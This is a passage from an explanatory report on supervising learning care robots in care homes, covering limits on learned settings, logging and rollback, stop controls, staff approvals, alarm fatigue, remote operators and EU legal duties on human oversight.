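| Approach distance | 0.1 m closer each week, but never below 0.8 m | Coming closer more quickly, but still never below 0.8 m |
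| Walking speed | Slower at once, for two weeks | Staying slower for longer, or going faster |
| Wording of a reminder | Which approved sentence it uses | Any new sentence |
| When to enter a bedroom or report a fall | Nothing | The robot never learns these; people set them |

Restricting the robot's wording prevents it from learning to use emotional appeals. Andriella and colleagues want designers to restrict such appeals unless users or other key people explicitly allow them.

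The approach distance starts at 1.2 metres. Each week, software outside the learning component sets the new distance to the largest of three numbers:

- the distance the robot proposes;
- the distance at the start of the week minus 0.1 m;
- 0.8 m.

If the robot proposes 0.7 metres in the first week, the largest of 0.7, 1.1 and 0.8 is 1.1, so it stops there. If it keeps proposing 0.7, it will stop at 1.0 metres in the second week, 0.9 in the third and 0.8, the limit, in the fourth. It cannot get there sooner, so Mrs Hale and the staff have several chances to object. The software has to measure each change from the distance at the start of the week, or the robot could take all four steps of 0.1 metres in one afternoon.

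The distance a robot keeps from a resident needs a maximum as well as a minimum. A robot that backs off every time she flinches may end up too far away for her to hear it.

Separate limits on distance and speed can also miss their combined effect. A robot approaching at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 2.4 seconds. If it learns to stop at 0.8 metres and someone also approves a speed of 0.65 metres per second, it would cover those 0.8 metres in 1.2 seconds. Each change may look modest, but together they halve the time a resident has to step aside. The home should therefore also set a minimum time, for example two seconds.

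### Approving, recording and testing changes

Budgets save staff from approving everything. With five adjustable settings for each of 40 residents, the robot has 200 settings to learn. If it asked about each one weekly and each request took two minutes, staff would spend nearly seven hours a week answering. If only 5% of the settings needed approval, they would spend 20 minutes.

A request for a change should show the old value, the new value and the evidence. Andriella and colleagues also want a person to approve some kinds of robot initiative in advance, such as giving unnecessary reminders or encouraging people to do what is supposedly best for them. Such initiatives can reduce a resident's independence even when each one is small.

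The robot should record every change, including those within its budget. A useful entry might read: "9 March. Mrs Hale. Approach distance reduced from 1.1 to 1.0 metres because she stepped towards the robot on six of eight visits." A care worker who reads this may realise that Mrs Hale stepped forward because she couldn't hear, and then turn up the robot's volume and restore the old distance.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want the log to show when someone enables, pauses or reverses personalisation, and the robot to show when it is uncertain. They note that few datasets record changes of settings, staff handovers or consent over time, although these strongly affect how well a robot works. But a log can also expose private information. An entry such as "slower because of pain" is a health record, so the home should restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

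Before releasing a larger change, the supplier can replay recorded walks in simulation and compare what the old and new versions would do. If the new version makes no serious mistakes in 300 representative walks, the supplier can be 95% confident, by a common statistical rule, that its true error rate is below about 1% (3 in 300). At 200 walks a week, the home would collect that many in about a week and a half. But a 1% error rate would still mean two serious mistakes a week, so a change that could cause a fall needs much more testing.

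A replay also can't show how Mrs Hale would have reacted to the new behaviour. The home can therefore try the change first with a few residents who have agreed to it, while a care worker walks alongside. It should also repeat the January acceptance test about once a month, which would reveal drift even if each change had stayed within its limit.

### Pausing, resetting and rolling back

Pausing stops learning but keeps everything the robot has already learned, including any bad habit. A reset deletes what the robot has learned about a resident and restores the standard settings for her. A rollback brings back an earlier version that worked. If the robot has learned Mrs Hale's favourite route but has also started to crowd her, rolling back only the approach distance fixes the problem and keeps the route.

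Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues would have the robot return to a stable earlier version when an adaptation harms performance, safety or comfort. In the home, these signs should trigger a rollback:

- someone falls, or nearly falls, near the robot after a learned change;
- false alarms or missed calls for help increase after a change;
- a resident starts backing away from the robot, sending it away or stopping it more often;
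- the robot acts on information about the wrong person, or on a need that has passed;
- attendance rises while residents say they feel pressured.

After a fall, staff should roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. The other signs sometimes need a quick check first, because counts vary by chance. A resident who stops the robot twice a week on average will stop it six or more times in about one week in 60 even if nothing has changed, assuming the stops are independent. Among 40 such residents, at least one will do so in nearly half of all weeks. When a count jumps, staff should pause learning for that resident and ask her about it, then roll back if she dislikes the change or can't say.

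A rollback can fail in two ways. If the robot keeps the data that led to the bad habit, it may learn the habit again, so staff need to exclude those data too. The old version may also no longer suit the resident. If Mrs Hale has started using a walking frame since January, restoring the robot's January speed would put her at risk. For any setting that affects safety, the robot should use the more cautious of the old and current values until a care worker has checked.

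### Letting caregivers choose the material

Another way to limit learning is to have people supply the robot's information. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes Speaking Memories, a system that helps people with dementia talk about their past. Before a session, relatives or caregivers upload photographs and short notes to a website. They also answer questions about the person's life and care, such as what matters to the person, how he or she moves around and what makes personal care comfortable.

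During the session, the person chooses one of the photographs and talks about it with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. A nearby computer turns their speech into text and selects up to three pictures of their face for each turn. It combines these with the caregivers' notes, the conversation so far and instructions on speaking with people who have dementia. GPT-4o then writes the robot's reply. The website, the nearby computer and the robot are separate, so the researchers can change the robot without rebuilding the rest.

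The researchers first tried the system at two senior centres, then in assisted living and memory care. Seventeen people completed sessions, but they excluded five for whom they had no signed consent form. Of the remaining 12, 11 had dementia. Some used Pepper's own hardware, and others used a version with an added computer, microphone, speaker and camera.

| Measure | Pepper's own hardware | Added hardware |
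|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a reply | 9.25 seconds | 5.89 seconds |
| Interactions without technical trouble or a researcher's help | 84.8% | 100% |
| Replies that two raters judged coherent | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Participants' turns that were on topic | 64% | 55% |
| Participants' turns in which they talked about their own lives | 61% | 37% |

Participants rated the quality of the interaction 4.5 out of 5 and usability 4.0. Caregivers gave 4.5 for whether they would recommend the system, but only 3.5 for how natural the conversation was. They also wanted more flexible control through the website. One participant, who was agitated before the session, stopped after four exchanges.

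The added hardware clearly made the system faster. It didn't make people talk more about themselves, but different people used each version, and each group had only five or six people with dementia. GPT-4o both ran the conversations and scored the participants' answers. The results section refers to 16 participants and gives an average of 16.81 exchanges per session, but the 12 sessions it lists average 16.33. Some results may therefore include people whose data the researchers had said they would exclude.

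Each person took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether caregivers' choices keep a robot's behaviour suitable over months. It also had no comparison group using a robot without the caregivers' material. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that families and staff can prepare such material, and that most people with early dementia can then have a conversation based on it with a researcher and caregiver in the room.

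The design still makes the robot easier to control. If a photograph of her dead husband upsets a resident, a caregiver can delete it without having to find out what the robot has inferred from her reaction. But caregivers choose what to include, and a daughter may leave out the parts of her mother's life that her mother most wants to discuss, so the resident should help to choose where possible.

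Curating the material doesn't determine what happens to the recordings. Zhao and colleagues state that raw sensor data never go to a third-party platform, but they also describe passing face images to a hosted copy of GPT-4o and list their dependence on a commercial cloud model as a limitation. A home considering such a system should ask exactly which images leave the building.

### When personalisation is worth the risk

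Residents differ so much that a robot with one standard setting will suit some of them badly. Andriella and colleagues describe a robot that leads memory exercises for older people with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts the difficulty, the frequency of reminders and the type of encouragement to each person's ability, tiredness and motivation. Users can choose another exercise or switch the adaptation off, and therapists check whether the robot's estimates are correct. The robot stores only what it needs for the exercises, and users can have their history deleted.

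The benefit of personalisation itself is less clear. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which people learned more from a physical robot tutor than from a voice or an on-screen character. All three adapted to the learner, so the result shows the value of having a robot physically present. Andriella and colleagues think researchers may study the benefits of personalisation more than its risks. Their own account of the risks draws on the literature and expert workshops, not a new experiment, and they say the long-term effects remain underexplored.

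One risk is that residents become dependent on the robot. One care home resident reportedly refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. A robot that always reminds Mrs Hale may leave her less able to remember by herself, even while its attendance figures look excellent. The home could agree with her to leave out the reminder once a week and see how she manages. If she comes to rely on it completely, the home needs a plan for the day the robot breaks down or the supplier withdraws it. Staff can become dependent too, if they usually rely on the robot's reports and stop noticing how a resident is.

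The robot can harm privacy through what it infers and how it behaves, as well as through what it records. It might infer from Mrs Hale's pace, her stops and the time she gets up that she is in pain or sleeping badly, neither of which she has told anyone. If it waits outside the toilet on every walk with her but not with anyone else, everyone in the corridor can infer that she often needs the toilet.

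The home can avoid much of this by asking whether the robot needs to remember anything. Often a menu setting is enough, or the robot can respond to what Mrs Hale is doing at the time. Learning is most useful for tasks like timing reminders, where the right time varies between people, is tedious to set by hand and does little harm when slightly wrong. Learning is hardest to justify for persuasion, because the robot may harm residents by successfully persuading them.

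### Whether tight limits make learning useless

A supplier might object that a robot which needs a month to come 40 centimetres closer is hardly learning. A resident's needs can change overnight after a fall or a new medicine, and may change again before the robot has adapted. Limits can even preserve mistakes, because a robot that may never try a faster pace can't find out that Mrs Hale's hip has healed.

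The objection holds for uniform limits. A robot should be able to slow down or move away immediately, and it needs permission to try small, announced changes that speed it up or bring it closer. The budget restricts only what the robot does by itself, so a care worker can approve a larger change the same day if the need is urgent.

It is less convincing about speed in general. As the earlier calculation showed, telling two reminder styles apart for one resident could take three years of weekday sessions, so a robot that changed its style every few days would mostly be reacting to chance. A weekly limit does little harm when evidence builds up this slowly. But the same limit would only leave a resident straining to listen if it applied to volume, because the robot can measure well in a day whether she hears it at a given level.

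The home can find out which limits are too tight by recording how often the robot reaches them and what people decide when it asks to go further. If residents and staff approve 19 of 20 requests to move a reminder by more than two minutes, and nobody later regrets it, the home should raise that limit. If they refuse most requests to come closer to residents than the limit allows, the limit is preventing behavior residents don't want.

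## Supervising the robot day to day

Even a robot that learns within tight limits will sometimes stop for no obvious reason, raise a false alarm or leave someone behind, and a person has to deal with it. In the imaginary home, that person is usually the care worker on duty, who is also helping residents wash, dress and eat.

At the start of her shift, the care worker checks that the robot has charged and that its stop button works. During the morning she glances at it when it passes. She answers its requests for permission, such as to enter Mrs Hale's bedroom, and goes to look when it raises an alarm. If it does something wrong, she stops it. If it can't continue, she takes over, which may mean walking Mrs Hale to therapy herself and coming back to push the robot out of the corridor. Then she reports the fault so the next shift knows about it.

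A fault report needs only the time, the place, what the robot was doing, how staff responded and how long that took. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose judging care robots by accuracy and also by false alarms per day, time to recover from faults and staff workload. A home can calculate these last three measures from its fault reports, provided that staff can file one with a few taps.

### Who supervises in practice

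Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, gives an unusually detailed account of robots in private homes. Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm and a touchscreen, spent three weeks in 2015 with each of 18 people in Austria, Greece and Sweden who were 75 or older and lived alone. After two to four days of set-up, they used the robot by themselves, but each could phone one assigned researcher day or night. Engineers came to the house for harder faults.

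The robots were in use on 268 days in total, and some functions failed on many of them.

| Function | Days not working | Days partly working | Days fully working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | 21 | 39 | 208 |
| Emergency call | 31 | 82 | 155 |
| Calendar reminders | 103 | 147 | 18 |
| Picking up objects | 167 | 87 | 14 |

The stop command worked fully on 78% of days and failed completely on about one day in 13. Bajones reports scores of 83% and 87% for the two phases of the trials, but these count each day the command partly worked as half a day.

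Hobbit also made 555 emergency calls automatically, about two per day of use, and users made another 94. No real emergency happened during the trials. Many of the false calls came from the fall detector, and others from the exercise programme, because the robot mistook people's movements for a signal for help.

Almost every type of command to the robot ended in a cancellation about half the time, although the log also counted cases where someone gave a new command early or the robot started a job of its own. Other cancellations were real interventions, as when the robot drove out of its charging station without explaining why and people who didn't understand what it was doing stopped it.

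The older person supervised the robot, and a research team was available by phone. A household that buys a robot would have to pay someone else to provide that support.

A more recent case shows how little help there may be at home. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, who live in New Hampshire with a Stretch robot that a university laboratory is piloting. Several times a day it rolls into the living room. It asks Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and tells him to answer yes or no. It also reminds him to eat lunch or drink water. If it makes a mistake, Brenda is the person most likely to be there, and she uses a motorised wheelchair and already looks after her husband. The couple turned to robots because they couldn't find enough home carers, and the same shortage leaves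 few other people to supervise the robot.

In care homes, staff do most of the supervising. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that led indoor walking groups for people with severe dementia at a care hospital in Vienna, twice a week for a month. It drove by itself and played music, and one restless woman stayed closer to the group because she could follow the robot. About six in ten participants tried to use the robot, but they needed the physiotherapists' help with its touchscreen. When the robot got stuck, the therapists found it more of a burden than a help.

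Other care homes have used the humanoid robot Pepper. *Exploring Human Robot Interaction with the Elderly* (2020) reports on ten weeks in which Pepper appeared only in group sessions, 20 in all. *Care Workers Making Use of Robots* (Carros, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2022) followed care workers who used Pepper in their ordinary work for three months, for an average of 67 minutes a day and mostly with one resident at a time. Pepper improved care in some ways but did little to reduce their workload. If a worker had to stay with the robot throughout, supervision would take about 100 hours over the three months.

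The anthropologist James Wright found that robots could add to care workers' work. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes a Japanese care home where staff gave up on a lifting robot after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. When Pepper led exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. These findings come from one home with older machines, and a robot that drives itself would not need to be wheeled between rooms.

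Research projects can also make robots look easier to run than they are. *A protocol on the effects of interactive digital assistance on engagement* describes a planned hospital trial of the robot Pepper with surgery patients. The researchers had already tested the robot on site for three months, but still planned to have at least one of them watch it constantly to notice failures at once. A care home reading trial results should ask who watched the robot, and whether it could spare anyone to do the same.

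### A stop function that residents can use

The physiotherapists in Vienna wore a printed marker upside down on a lanyard. When one of them held it upright in front of the robot, the robot stopped and opened its full menu. This kept residents from changing the settings by accident, but the marker works only when the robot's camera and software are working. Residents also need a way to stop the robot without a marker.

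Residents need more than voice commands to control the robot. Speech recognition failed most of the time for most Hobbit users, who mainly relied on the touchscreen and on call buttons around the home. Recognition has improved greatly since 2015, but a resident whose voice is weak after a stroke may still be unable to make herself heard over a television. The robot should therefore stop whenever it may have heard "stop", "no", "wait" or a shout, since an unnecessary stop usually delays it by only a few seconds.

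Antony, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults*, asked 13 people aged 66 to 84 to help design small robots that move around on a wearer's clothes. The participants suggested controlling such a robot by tapping, pressing or slapping it, among other ways. One man pointed out that as people's eyesight fails, a robot needs more than one way of communicating. The participants were imagining robots they had tried only briefly, but a slap would be a good stop signal for a larger robot too, because it doesn't require good aim. The home's robot could have a pressure-sensitive band around its body, so that hitting the band at any point stops the robot.

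For a resident with poor sight, the main stop button should be large and raised, and placed where she can find it by touch whether sitting or standing. It should click, and the robot should say "I've stopped" so that she knows the press worked. Someone who can't reach the robot needs a second button on a pendant or on the arm of her chair. One Hobbit user pointed out that she couldn't have pressed the emergency button if she had been lying on the floor.

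A stop button should also work for residents who are confused. Some residents in Vienna pressed the screen at random, or pressed an icon and didn't let go. Many touchscreen buttons respond only when the finger lifts, so a stop button of that kind would fail for someone who holds it down. The stop button should respond to the first touch. A second press should never restart the robot, because a frightened person may press several times. Stopping should not require a menu or confirmation.

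When Hobbit users reached for the touchscreen, the robot sometimes mistook the moving hand for the "come closer" gesture. Bajones suggests that the robot wait up to 0.2 seconds before acting on a gesture made close to it, in case a touch follows. A more cautious rule would be to ignore "come closer" whenever somebody is already within reach.

Having several ways to stop the robot helps most if they don't fail together. Suppose a button and a pendant each fail on 8% of days, roughly as often as Hobbit's stop command. If the failures are independent, both will fail on 0.64% of days (0.08 × 0.08), or about two days a year instead of 29. But if both send their signal through the same computer, neither will work when it freezes, so at least one stop button needs its own connection to the motors. Staff should test every stop control at the start of a shift so that a fault lasts hours rather than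 weeks.

A robot should approach slowly even if it has a stop button. If Mrs Hale takes two seconds to find the button, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second will travel a metre before she presses it. At 0.2 metres per second, it will travel 40 centimetres.

### What happens after the robot stops

One man in the workshops run by Antony and colleagues wanted the robot to stop immediately, then ask whether to change what it was doing or give up altogether. The home's robot could likewise stop and ask Mrs Hale, "Shall I wait here or go away?" If she doesn't answer within half a minute, it should stay where it is and call a care worker.

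When a robot stops, it can cut power to its motors at once, brake first and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on to hold its position. Cutting the power is the simplest and often the safest choice for a robot that only rolls along the floor. But a robot holding a person could drop them if its power is cut, unless its joints have brakes that lock when the power goes off.

| What the robot is doing | Immediately after the stop signal | Afterwards |
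|---|---|---|
| Driving towards a resident | Brakes as hard as it safely can | Asks whether to wait or leave |
| Supporting a resident who leans on it | Slows down gradually, then locks its wheels | Stays still until she sits down or a care worker holds her |
| Lifting a resident | Stops moving but keeps its grip | A care worker decides whether to lower her or finish the lift |
| Standing in a bedroom | Stops | Leaves if the resident wants it to and the way is clear |

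The lift is the hardest case, because a resident can't be left hanging above the wheelchair while staff contact the supplier. Returning her to the bed may be safer early in the lift, and continuing to the chair may be safer near the end, but either movement could injure her if she is in pain or her arm is trapped. The robot can't reliably detect either problem. A care worker therefore has to be within reach before a lift begins, and needs a manual way to lower the resident slowly without the robot's computer or battery. The home should have the care worker practise this with a weighted dummy.

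A stopped robot can also be in the way. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that care homes must keep evacuation routes clear, which limits where larger robots can wait. Staff therefore need to be able to release the wheels and push the robot aside, even when it has no power.

It isn't always obvious when a robot needs help. In Vienna, the robot sometimes stood still for a long time and then continued by itself. Gerling and colleagues explain that robots usually stop to let people pass, and that their navigation software treats most obstacles as fixed, which doesn't work well in a busy corridor. The Vienna robot rarely failed, but it did so once because its on-board computer lost power. A therapist watching it couldn't easily tell a long pause from a failure. Hobbit's software could also get stuck in a loop when a message between two of its programs went missing.

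A robot that pauses should explain why ("I'm waiting for people to pass"), and call for help if it hasn't moved after a set time, perhaps two minutes. A separate timer should trigger the call, since software stuck in a loop may not be able to.

The robot should also be careful about whom it asks for help. Bajones had pairs of people build Lego models while a robot carried bricks and instructions between them. In one of three rounds, a hidden researcher made the robot get lost, miss its target or run into something, and it asked for a push. The helper was usually the person who had given the last command, even after several failures. In a care home, Mrs Hale might feel that she has to push a heavy robot because she sent for it, so the robot should call staff and tell her that she needn't do anything.

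### What approvals cost

Each time the robot asks permission, a care worker has to interrupt what she is doing, read the request, perhaps look in on the resident, and answer. Suppose this takes 90 seconds, and the robot makes three requests a day for each of the 40 residents:

40 × 3 × 90 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 3 hours.

If the robot asks staff to approve only one request in ten, they spend 18 minutes a day on approvals. The frequency of interruptions also matters. Over a 12-hour day, 120 requests would interrupt staff every six minutes, which would make it hard to help anyone in the shower, while twelve would interrupt them once an hour.

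These figures should be compared with the work the robot saves. If a care worker needs six minutes to walk a resident to therapy, a robot that escorts all 40 residents each day saves at most four hours. If the robot asked staff about everything, its questions would take up three of those hours, and alarms, rescues and fault reports could easily take up the fourth.

Which requests the robot asks staff about matters as much as how many. Suppose the robot would get three of the day's 120 requests wrong. If it asked about 12 requests chosen at random, staff would see one of those mistakes only about every three days. If it asked whenever it was unsure, staff would see more of the mistakes but miss every one the robot was confident about. The home should therefore keep approvals mainly for the steps it has set to ask-first mode, such as entering a bedroom, where the robot must ask however confident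 it is. For other steps, the robot should ask when it is unsure.

An approval is also worthless if the person gives it without thinking. People in the Hobbit trials suggested a short delay before the robot accepts "OK" to a reminder or a safety checklist, so that a user wouldn't press it out of habit without checking the stove. With 12 requests a day, a three-second delay would take 36 seconds of staff time. The delay may not be enough, since people can get used to waiting three seconds without reading. Asking the care worker to choose between two specific answers, such as "Mrs Hale is dressed" and "I haven't checked", would make it harder to agree without thinking.

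Staff also need to be able to answer from wherever they are. Over two years, Manavi and Carros worked with 23 participants from four care facilities to develop a phone app for controlling the robot Pepper. Care workers could use the app to configure Pepper for individual residents and program it without writing code. As a result, they found the robot more useful and its use increased. People who have set up a robot themselves would probably also notice sooner when it behaves oddly, but the finding about usefulness doesn't show this.

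### Why supervisors miss errors

Watching for rare faults is difficult even for conscientious people. If the robot makes one serious mistake in 500 walks and does 200 walks a week, someone who watched every walk would see a mistake about every two and a half weeks. The rest of the time she would see the robot working correctly, and she would reasonably start to pay attention to something else.

Over-trust makes this worse. In a 2016 laboratory experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a simulated fire, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. That study wasn't about care, and a care worker who sees the same robot every day has much more chance to learn its weaknesses. People may also fail to report a fault because they blame themselves. In the Hobbit trials, when the robot didn't respond as expected, some users weren't sure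 whether it was malfunctioning or they had done something wrong.

A robot's failures to act are especially easy to miss. Hobbit's reminders often failed, but nothing alerts staff when a reminder doesn't come. In the imaginary home, they might not notice until a resident misses therapy. To catch these failures sooner, software can check the therapist's timetable against the robot's record of completed reminders and message staff about any that are missing.

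Too many alarms cause the opposite problem, called alarm fatigue. People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. Most of the research on it comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors constantly go off when no action is needed. Hobbit's 555 false calls show how a care robot could have the same effect. If the home's robot raised two false alarms a day and one resident fell near it every two weeks, only one alarm in 29 would be real, and it would be normal for a nurse to respond to it slowly.

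Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more falls. Instead, the robot can look again from another angle or ask the person whether she is all right before it calls anyone. It should also use different sounds for a possible fall and a low battery. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may switch off a system whose alerts add to their mental load, even if it works well technically. If a home finds the robot switched off every evening, it should check the alarm records before faulting the night staff.

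Another problem is that the better a machine does a job, the less practice people get at doing it, yet they must take over in situations the machine can't handle, which tend to be the difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and direct evidence from care robots is scarce.

Still, it could plausibly happen in a care home. A robot might walk every resident to therapy for six months, then break down on a morning when two care workers are off sick. The remaining staff might have forgotten that Mrs Hale needs to rest halfway and that her neighbour turns left when he should turn right, and some may never have known. The facility where Stegner and colleagues tested Stretch was often short of staff or relied on temporary workers, so the person taking over could be on her first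 shift.

Care workers should stay in practice by helping residents walk themselves some of the time, although this uses some of the time the robot saves. If they did one walk in ten, at six minutes each, it would take 24 minutes of staff time a day across the home. The home should also keep a printed list of how each resident walks and what help they need, and rehearse a morning without the robot a few times a year.

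### Remote operators

A supplier can offer to relieve staff of some of this work by having a remote operator watch the robot and drive it when it gets stuck. For a person living alone, this may be the only realistic source of quick help. The operator could steer the robot out from behind a chair or check a suspected fall before calling an ambulance. She would also see the same fault in many homes and could recognise a pattern that people in any one home would miss.

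The operator needs a clear view of the robot's surroundings. When Stegner and colleagues had researchers steer the Stretch robot from out of sight, its own camera wasn't good enough, so they added three more. Each extra camera makes driving safer but also shows a stranger more of the resident's home. If the video blurred faces or showed only the outlines of furniture, an operator could perhaps still free a stuck robot, but couldn't judge whether a person on the floor is conscious.

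Studies of remote driving can easily leave out the resident's perspective. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), participants in a separate room used a mouse and keyboard to drive a video-call robot around a home-like laboratory in Sweden. A Pepper robot in the living room played the older person they visited. This is a sensible way to test controls, but it can't show whether a resident would object to someone driving the robot into the bedroom. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, people felt least in control with the robot that a professional operated remotely.

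A remote operator may also be too busy to help. Suppose each robot needs her twice in a 12-hour day, for an average of ten minutes each time. With ten robots, she is busy for 200 of the 720 minutes, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four minutes. With 30 robots, she is busy for 600 minutes, and the average wait rises to 50 minutes. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that requests arrive at random, but it shows why a buyer should ask how many robots each operator covers and how long the slowest tenth of requests wait.

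The connection can also lag or fail. If half a second passes between the camera image and the arrival of the operator's command, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres, and her reaction time adds to that distance. The collision sensors have to keep working while she drives, and the robot should stop by itself if it loses contact with her.

Residents can keep some control if the robot treats the operator as a visitor. The robot should announce the operator by name and say why she wants to connect before her camera comes on, for example "Anna from the support centre would like to help me get unstuck". A light should stay on while she is watching. Mrs Hale can refuse, in which case the robot waits for a care worker, and her stop button overrides the operator's controls at any time. The difficult case is a suspected fall when Mrs Hale doesn't answer. She should decide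 in advance whether the operator may look without asking in that case. If she agrees, the robot should tell her afterwards who looked and for how long.

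## Meeting the legal duties of oversight and settling liability

A care home is only partly free to decide how people will stop, watch and correct its robot. In the European Union, the legal duties come from several laws, most of them aimed at the manufacturer. Lawmakers changed the content and dates of these duties in July 2026.

### EU rules and their dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The timetable below is for a care robot, as of early December 2026.

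| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain AI practices | In force since February 2025 |
| New product liability rules | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in medical devices and some other products | 2 August 2028 |
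| Extra AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

A robot can count as high-risk because of what its AI is used for. The listed use most relevant to care is emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A robot that reads Mrs Hale's face to judge whether she is upset would probably qualify. A robot that only detects pain or tiredness would not, because the Act treats those as physical states. The Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so a robot that tracked whether care workers seemed irritable would be illegal.

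A robot's AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and that product needs an independent body's assessment before sale. Under the July amendment, a safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that features which only assist users or improve performance are not automatically subject to high-risk duties, provided their failure poses no such danger. Learned walking speeds may not meet this condition, even if a supplier calls them a convenience, because a wrong speed can make someone fall.

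The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* narrows this route considerably by requiring independent assessment for six categories of machinery, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector that triggers braking for people and keeps learning during use would fall into this category. Software that adapts to each resident's walking speed within a fixed speed cap probably would not, because the cap performs the safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category includes a detector that the manufacturer trained before delivery and then froze.

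### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
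- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it has decided;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider builds in the oversight measures it can and tells the deployer which others to arrange. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell its workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. A home is unlikely to meet these duties by assigning oversight to a care worker who spends the morning helping people shower.

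However, neither article will apply directly to most care robots. The July amendment moved machinery to a separate list and directed the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that this should save manufacturers from having the same safety component assessed twice.

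The Commission must carry over the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers such as care homes. A manufacturer may therefore have to design the robot for human oversight while the home has no duty under the Act to provide an overseer. The home's duties would come from employment and care law instead. If the robot also recognises emotions, Article 26 would apply to that function from December 2027.

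In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves machinery without AI-specific safeguards until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation is right that nobody yet knows how completely the safeguards will carry over. But the AI Act's duties for such products now start on the same day, 2 August 2028, so the change adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation also contains rules about learning, though none on bias or training data, so the confederation overstates its case when it says that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

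Any home that uses an AI robot must already take measures to help its staff understand the system, taking account of their training and the residents it serves. Since July 2026, the AI Act has stated that the home need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Machines that change after delivery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards a machine has on delivery and those they can foresee from the ways it is meant to change afterwards. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

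A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It must communicate what it is going to do and why in a way that operators understand. The regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, so a manufacturer shouldn't make safety depend on a care worker watching a screen for long periods.

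The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The stop must supplement other protective measures, not replace them, so a manufacturer can't rely on it alone to protect people if the robot learns to move at a dangerous speed.

The rules for autonomous mobile machines could affect remote operators. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the supervisor may only start or stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when this function is inactive. Steering the robot around a chair goes beyond these actions, so the supplier would also have to meet the rules on remote control, including an automatic stop if the operator loses control.

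The manufacturer of a self-evolving machine must make it possible to record safety-related decisions made by the machine's software-based safety systems, and these records must be kept for one year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years. The only purpose of both kinds of record is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured resident no right to see them.

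A care home that alters its robot can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change counts as a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. Adding a lifting arm might qualify, but choosing a slower speed in the menu would not. Some robots for private homes may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes many household appliances that other EU safety laws cover.

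### Medical claims and the care-robot standard

EU medical-device law applies when the manufacturer intends a product for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. Reminding Mrs Hale about therapy and walking beside her isn't a medical purpose, but the law would cover the same robot if the manufacturer sold it to retrain people's gait after a stroke. Whether the law applies can therefore depend as much on the supplier's brochure as on the hardware.

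Medical devices stayed on the AI Act's main list in July 2026, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to AI in devices that need independent assessment. Manufacturers can assess many of the simplest devices themselves, and AI in those is not high-risk by this route. A care home therefore can't determine its oversight duties just from knowing that a robot is a medical device.

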